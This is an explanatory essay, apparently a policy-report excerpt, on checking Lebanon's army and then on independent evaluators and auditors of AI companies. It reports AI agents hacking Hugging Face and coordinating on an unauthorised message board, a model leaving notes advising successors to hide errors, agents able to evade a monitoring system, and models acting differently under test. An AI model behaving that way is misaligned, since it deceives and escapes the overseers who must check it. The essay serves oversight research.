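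It is hard to classify that fear as inability or unwillingness. The army is unable to do the job if an order to attack Hezbollah would split it along sectarian lines, but unwilling if it would hold together and win but refuses because of the terrible harm that would result. Cruise reports that analysts disagree about whether the army would obey such an order.

An army that cannot do the job needs equipment, pay and training. Threatening it achieves little, as with a militia whose effort hardly reduces attacks. An unwilling army or government needs a better reason to act, and Lebanon's leaders may have the same worry as Powell's ally. According to Israel National News' *US seeks southern Lebanon ceasefire in exchange for greater pressure*, the June agreement lets Israel stay until Hezbollah has fully disarmed. After that, Lebanon would have less leverage to make Israel leave. Withdrawing village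 by village reduces this risk because each side gives up only a little at a time. The process has stalled because Israel will not withdraw further until it is satisfied that the first villages are clear.

The kinds of site the army clears are one clue to whether it lacks equipment or is avoiding political risk. Clearing a tunnel in open country takes more engineering than searching a garage, but searching a garage in a village that supports Hezbollah is politically riskier. If the army cleared 18 of 20 known tunnels but searched only two of 20 suspect garages, a shortage of equipment would not explain the difference. The army's actual record is somewhat similar, in that it has cleared tunnels and rocket positions but reportedly stays out of homes.

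A lack of legal authority could produce the same pattern. The Washington Institute's *Making Lebanon's Pilot Zones Work at the Tampa Talks and Beyond* argues that the government must give soldiers legal cover to search private property. If soldiers began searching homes within weeks of getting that cover, without new equipment, the lack of authority had probably been holding them back. If they still stayed out, fear or reluctance would be the more likely cause. Donors could test the army's claim about equipment by supplying disposal teams and seeing whether the army then destroys the caches it has already found.

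The explosives case is some evidence that the government is willing to enforce, because it went ahead despite real political damage. The trial will be better evidence than the charges. In the 1990s the Palestinian police arrested militants after attacks on Israel and, according to newspaper reports, quietly released them a few weeks later.

The most direct test would use tips about particular sites. The Washington Institute proposes that Israel share intelligence with the army and that independent technical teams inspect and certify each site, according to Lebanon 24's Arabic-language *أربعة أشهر على اتفاق الاطار بلا تقدم*. The teams could also record how soon soldiers arrived, whether they searched, and what they left behind. Their independence would be essential because Israel has a reason to exaggerate and the army has a reason to report success. One empty house would prove little, since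 the tip may have been wrong. But if surveillance repeatedly showed people removing weapons just after the army received a tip, someone was probably warning Hezbollah. Poor equipment or fear of civil war would not explain that pattern.

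## Judging the reports of outside evaluators at AI companies

Nobody outside an AI company can recheck an evaluator's work the way a second inspection team in southern Lebanon can return to a village and find a weapons cache the first team missed. The most capable models are often unreleased, the company treats its training records as trade secrets, and it keeps both on its own computers. The public therefore relies on evaluators the company has chosen to admit.

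Publishing the evidence would help other experts more than ordinary readers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers at both organisations had the data but were still unsure how to interpret it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Some outside evaluators, called *embedded evaluators*, now work inside AI companies with access close to that of an employee. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which has to let its examiners in, an AI company can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes.

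### Questions to ask about an evaluation

A reader who cannot check the evidence can still check the terms on which the evaluator worked. These include who chose the evaluator and who paid it, what it could see, and who decided which employees it could talk to. They also include whether the company could redact the report or stop its publication, and whether the evaluator could disclose any requests the company refused.

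METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. The 11-week study at Anthropic, published in November 2026, measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026, six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could deceive the company without being noticed.

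| | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Apollo's assessment of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the evaluator? | METR ran the exercise and the companies volunteered; they paid nothing | Anthropic invited METR and paid nothing | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| What could it see? | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public facts about their use and monitoring | Scores of unreleased models, training and computing data, staff surveys | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods |
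| Whom could it interview? | No details in the executive summary | About 15 key staff, with the most sensitive topics excluded | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| What could the company redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Could the company block publication? | No, but it could withdraw silently before approving its own information | Not the overall conclusions about risk | Not the conclusions, but it can limit the use of what employees say |
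| Could the evaluator disclose refusals? | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant, but not withdrawals | Yes, including whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Yes |

None of these arrangements lets a company rewrite the evaluator's main conclusion. If Apollo concludes that OpenAI would probably not notice a deceptive model, it can publish that. The remaining doubts are mostly about what the evaluator never saw or had to leave out.

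Companies' option to withdraw silently from METR's four-company report could hide serious problems. Suppose 60 companies join such a programme, 20 of them have a serious problem, and half of those 20 withdraw before publication. The published report would then show a serious problem at ten of 50 companies, or 20%, when the rate among all who joined was 33%. METR's executive summary names four participants but does not indicate whether a fifth had joined and left. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this, although fewer companies might then agree to take part.

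METR also admitted that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful researchers leave out weak claims anyway, but METR attributed these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. Readers can reasonably assume that it was more likely to drop a borderline claim if the claim was unflattering.

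### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, because a large acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone was prepared for them. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access, which covered scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing figures and surveys of how much AI helped each team. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

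METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the company's best-informed people on this question. They met often with METR's staff, collected data and gave feedback on the analysis. They were probably the best people for METR to consult, but their role also gave Anthropic some influence over how METR understood the evidence.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

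METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little thought into them and one person's productivity is not the whole company's.

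METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had a *redaction right*, meaning it could remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that they relied on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

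Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

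This argument for redaction is reasonable, but a company could also use it to withhold embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot tell when it has done so. An evaluator who has read the full text can help by judging the redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI, it compared the public and full versions and found the redactions justified on balance.

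### Which of the findings can outsiders check?

Outsiders will be able to check part of the main estimate. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 for the acceleration, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. If Anthropic releases those models, other researchers can test them and check the scores. The explanation for the scores is harder to check, because AI assistance, better data or a few brilliant employees could each produce the same jump.

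METR's finding about future progress is even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it and readers have little besides METR's word to rely on. METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times as new information arrived.

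METR's willingness to publish bad news about a company would be evidence of its independence, but a report that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed was not obviously bad news. It was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for slower progress. But the company was also preparing to sell its shares to the public, and investors may welcome faster research.

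A second METR report, published the same day, is better evidence. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An investor might forgive that, but it is a criticism of how honestly or carefully the company informed the public about risk.

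METR had already criticized the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought the company had overlooked a way AI research could speed up substantially.

The most useful check would be for a second organisation to examine the same unredacted evidence before seeing METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. That would reveal whether the redactions hid anything important, but Congress would still need experts to judge whether METR had interpreted the data correctly.

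### Anthropic's three levels of access

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would also have a team of six embedded evaluators, separate from the assessment of research speed. They have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

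METR's publication rights are stronger in this arrangement. Anthropic can redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. If these terms had applied to the assessment of research speed, Anthropic could perhaps still have removed the training details, but each redaction would have had to fall within an agreed category.

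METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

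SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. A company has good reason to test a new evaluator's discretion before trusting it with secrets, but the evaluator then does its first reviews while hoping the company will move it to a higher level. Readers should be more cautious about those reviews, particularly because Anthropic can prevent their publication.

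### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In September 2026, after Amodei promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports and said that evaluators could normally disclose major redactions.

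One OpenAI project that summer had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

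OpenAI's November agreements are with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

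Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as the first phase of its embedded assessments and as support for its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, but he takes OpenAI's silence about the September pledge as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

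Mowshowitz is right that these terms do not amount to employee-level access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Many employees also lack access to some projects, but the company does not normally choose which colleagues they may question. OpenAI could still keep the pledge in a later phase. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to an employee's, although it excludes the models' architecture.

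### What employees can safely say

Interviews can reveal problems that appear in none of the records an evaluator asked for, because employees may know about them. If the company picks the interviewees, it can leave those employees out. Suppose three people in a team of 30 know that a monitor has failed. An evaluator who interviews ten people chosen at random has about a 72% chance of interviewing at least one of the three, but a company that picks the ten and wants to hide the failure can reduce that chance to zero.

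Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, and if Apollo disclosed a refusal, readers would at least know that something is missing.

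However, a request for attestation may reveal who talked. If only two of the approved interviewees knew about a failed monitor, OpenAI's managers can narrow the source down to those two as soon as Apollo asks about it. The factory worker in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model faced the same danger when a raid followed a complaint. A similar remedy might work here, with Apollo routinely asking OpenAI to attest to a long list of statements, most of which no employee had raised. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would also help.

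Employees may also be unsure what they are allowed to say. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher for sharing confidential information with an evaluator, and the researcher says that talking to evaluators was part of the job. Outsiders could not tell who was right without knowing what the researcher shared and what the rules allowed. Dismissing someone for leaking secrets can be legitimate, even if they leaked them to an evaluator, but colleagues who do not know exactly what the researcher did wrong may tell evaluators as little as possible. Anthropic's rule that staff can treat METR's team as colleagues, with three listed exceptions, gives employees a clearer idea of what is safe to say.

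### Money and continued access

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting no money from AI companies, though it uses a large quantity of free AI computing from them for its research. Most of its income comes from donors, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the organization had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need a company's fee to survive. But donors who worry about AI might be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones.

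Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review. This rule covers an individual's shares but not the interests of the evaluating organisation as a whole. Goodfire is a more complicated case. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This may make models safer, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

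An evaluator that takes no fee can still be afraid of losing access. In the earlier example, the inspection firm lost four years of work for the factory by honestly reporting a violation. If an AI company behaved the same way, an evaluator that wrote a critical report would lose four future assessments. Even an evaluator that cares only about safety might soften its criticism to keep those assessments, because it expects to prevent more harm with access than without it.

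Without access from the developer, outside evaluators often produce no evaluation at all. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

METR investigated a 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the earlier data. Their persistence got them more data, but they could not have asked about gaps they did not notice.

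METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

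So far, METR has kept its access after criticizing the companies. Anthropic gave it more access after the critical review in May, and OpenAI signed a new agreement less than a month after METR and Redwood published the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much stronger the criticism would have been if METR had not needed the companies to invite it back. The companies were also under unusual political pressure to admit evaluators in late 2026, and may become more selective about whom they admit if that pressure fades.

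### When AI agents read the evidence

Evaluators may need AI to review the evidence. Suppose a company provides 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work, and 50 of them show an agent hiding a mistake. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take one person about four years of full-time work. An AI agent could read them much faster, but the evaluator would then have to trust the agent when it reports finding no problems, much as the public has to trust the evaluator.

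If the AI reader finds 40 of the 50, the evaluator is unlikely to find the other ten by rereading a random sample, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The evaluator would do better to mix in altered transcripts that show an agent hiding a mistake. As with a human inspector, 59 detections in a row would be good evidence that the AI reader catches at least 95% of examples like those. The evaluator would still learn little about kinds of concealment it did not think to plant.

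The choice of AI reader also matters, because the reader might be a model made by the company under review. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that one of its models had begun during training to leave notes advising its successors to hide errors from users. A related model might overlook such notes or help conceal them. A rival company's model would be more independent, but no developer wants to send its secret transcripts to a rival. The evaluator could instead run a freely downloadable model on the company's premises, though that model might be less capable.

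Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier research. The altered transcripts therefore have to look real, and the company should not know which ones they are. Keeping this from the company is difficult if evaluators prepare the transcripts on its computers. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluations, points out that evaluators, like developers, have information to protect, and finds that proposals for secure evaluation rarely consider this. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, the two researchers used devices issued by OpenAI, and someone accompanied them on site.

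## Licensing and supervising the auditors of AI developers

AI companies chose to give access to the evaluators described in the previous section. Some outside audits will soon be compulsory. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, California will regulate who may do such work, and a bill in Congress would do both. The White House and the European Union (EU) rely on voluntary commitments from companies. Each arrangement needs someone who would notice if an auditor did its job badly.

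### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. From 2028 they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with these rules and follow their own plan. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws that do not require an audit.

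The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules forbid an open reward for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business still has a reason to report favorably.

The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes or copies. This protects trade secrets but leaves little record for anyone who later wants to check the auditor's work.

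The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. During the debate, the Senate's Republican leader objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. After amendments, the Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. However, no official checks an auditor's competence before it starts work.

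It is also unclear who will do the work. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules and can hire AI experts, but will struggle to fit that expertise into their auditing methods. Specialist evaluators have the expertise but test models instead of auditing compliance. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from a new auditing profession, but the gap they describe is real. Some evaluators may not qualify, because the Act does not define "financial interest" and a lawyer might question the free computing that METR receives from AI companies.

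A clean report will also mean less than it seems to, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its plan, not whether the plan was good enough. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since one that promises ten safety tests and runs nine has to explain the deviation, while one that promises a single test and runs it complies.

The state receives only a redacted version of the audit report, so it could easily tell if an audit was missing but not if it was careless. It might learn of a careless audit in other ways, because developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and the Act protects employees who warn the state about dangers or violations. If an employee revealed that a safety monitor had been broken for a year, officials could ask why the auditor had not noticed. However, the Act protects the developer's staff but not the auditor's, who would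 know best which checks the auditor skipped.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California's two laws, signed on 9 September 2026, have the opposite gap. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can investigate auditors, remove them and refer them to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees, so the agency has a source of information that Illinois lacks.

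Registration mostly checks auditors' paperwork. Auditors must describe their procedures and list their qualifications. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. These records would help the agency investigate a complaint, but the law does not require it to inspect a sample of them. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

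Legislators also weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope for an offer soon afterward.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must set up procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest, keep poor records or depart from proper standards. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any company, so the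 agency could not learn from these reports that an organisation had missed a dangerous flaw.

Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. An early version of the bill gave them a strong reason to, because courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care (see CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit, or to look for a lenient auditor, than they would have had under the early version.

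Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for designating these organisations by May 2027 and to open the register the same year. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to embed verifiers inside AI companies, have them check developers' safety plans, and require a government-verified "kill switch". Embedding would help verifiers see more, but the state would still need a way to judge their work.

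### The FRONTIER Act would combine audits and licences

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes furthest. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

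Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, not just whether it had followed its own plan.

A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and would be better able to check them than any state regulator. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the government could demand the unredacted version and the evidence behind it. The government could also order a backcheck at any time, meaning another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. However, the bill does not set how often to order backchecks or require a different verifier to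 do them.

The official would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that seriously departed from its approved methods, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

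It would be difficult to prove that a verifier reached the wrong conclusion, because the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a verifier could defend almost any verdict by assuming large enough benefits. It would be easier to prove that a verifier skipped tests.

The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This is defensible because no verifier could pay for a catastrophe, and careful firms might refuse the work if one lawsuit could ruin them. But it means that the risk of losing their licence has to deter verifiers from doing the job badly.

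Suppose a verifier expects its licence to bring in $100 million of future profit and can save $2 million a year by skipping the hardest tests. The threat of losing the licence deters this only if skipping the tests raises the yearly chance of losing it by more than two percentage points. If only a disaster would expose the omission, and skipping the tests raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the threat is 20 times too weak. Repeat assessments with a 5% yearly chance of exposing the omission would be enough.

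The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill targets. Developers would then face a single set of rules, but states could not step in if the federal official was lax. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would not begin until a year after the first suitable licence was issued, so an administration could postpone it indefinitely by not issuing any licences.

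### Voluntary commitments in Washington and Brussels

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls on each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee follow up on what they find.

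The National Law Review points out that the accord is not legally binding, sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish the results and names no agency to supervise compliance. A determined board committee could still do a lot. For example, it could hire a second evaluator, and it would not need permission to see trade secrets. But if the committee ignored a bad report, the public might never know the report existed.

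The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies when a company needs an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it could excuse a company that searched half-heartedly or offered terms no good evaluator would accept.

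The company chooses the evaluator under the EU code too. The European Commission cannot revoke an evaluator's licence, because no such licence exists, but since August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine their developers. It could therefore repeat an evaluator's tests and compare the results.

| Rules | Who selects and pays the auditor | Who can discipline the auditor | What the supervisor could detect |
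|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer | Nobody under the Act | A missing audit, or problems that incidents and employees reveal |
| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | The state agency, by removal or suspension | Conflicts of interest, poor records and misconduct that someone reports |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | The developer | A federal official, by revoking the licence | Skipped work and missed flaws, if the official orders repeat assessments |
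| White House accord | The developer | No public body | Nothing, since there is no public supervisor |
| EU code | The developer | No public body, though the Commission can fine the developer | Wrong results, if the Commission repeats the tests |

### How much should an auditor take on trust?

Two auditors can both declare a developer's safeguards sound even though one checked the evidence and the other mostly relied on the company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

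| Level | How far the auditor depends on the company's honesty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily; the auditor mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Less; the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again; the auditor takes few claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
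| AAL-4 | Hardly at all; the auditor can rule out any deception that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company presents one model as its most capable while its staff secretly use a stronger one. An auditor at the first level might test the weaker model thoroughly and never learn of the stronger one. At the second level, the auditor might notice that the company was using more computing power than its declared models needed. But a company willing to falsify its computing records could still hide the stronger model. To rule that out, an auditor would need evidence the company could not forge. Chip records and network taps might provide it, but they are not ready for this use.

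An auditor at the highest level would also face organisational obstacles, because it would need deep access to several rival companies and security good enough to protect all their secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to make the top two levels possible. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a company may alter a model within days of an audit.

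An assurance level describes how an auditor is supposed to work, so someone still has to check that the auditor worked that way. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could find skipped tests and unsupported conclusions by reading auditors' files. But if it saw only those files, as the PCAOB does, it could not tell whether a company had hidden a model from a diligent auditor. To detect that, it would also need some access to the companies.

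The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also written a standard for evaluators called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum strengthens each evaluator's position in negotiations, because a company that wants to control a report can easily replace one evaluator that objects, but not if every respected evaluator refuses the same terms. But the standard has no legal force, and a new evaluator could win business by ignoring it. It also covers the terms on which an evaluator works rather than the quality of its work, so a careless evaluator could still meet it.

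Evaluators have reason to want this protection. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both state laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to leave editorial control to evaluators and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

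### Should private verifiers compete?

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which the government sets a level of safety and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers choose which regulator to use. The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar idea and welcomed the FRONTIER Act.

The main argument for such a market is that AI changes faster than governments can write technical rules. A private verifier that invents a better test can start using it the next day. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed standards in law. Private firms can also pay enough to hire people whom AI companies would otherwise employ. Fathom adds that all the verifiers would answer to one public standard, and that the government could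 revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that verifiers will compete to please the developers who hire them by meeting the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval. Customers may not correct the problem, because someone who buys an AI service does not bear most of the harm if the service helps a stranger build a weapon.

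A verifier's speed could matter far more to a developer than its fee. Suppose each week of delay in releasing a model costs the developer $20 million. If one verifier takes eight weeks and another takes two for the same fee, choosing the faster one saves the developer $120 million. Developers would have the strongest reason to choose a fast verifier if they needed a certificate before each release. The FRONTIER Act requires regular reports instead, so a slow verifier would not by itself delay a release.

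Scholl also doubts that governments will punish verifiers hard enough. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The same could happen with AI verifiers. If three verifiers each served two developers, revoking one licence would leave the other two with 50% more work. A supervisor would need spare capacity, or penalties short of revocation, to make its threats credible.

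Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The objection is right if every verifier gets an equal share of the work. A supervisor could instead check verifiers' findings and give more assignments to those that did best. Verifiers would then compete to find flaws, but the supervisor would have to measure their accuracy well enough to rank them.

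This would also require a different source of money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit that would select and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would have come to roughly $10–50 million for each leading company in 2025. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. If the companies ran the fund together, they might still favor lenient assessors, so they should not control its board.

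### The case for government evaluators

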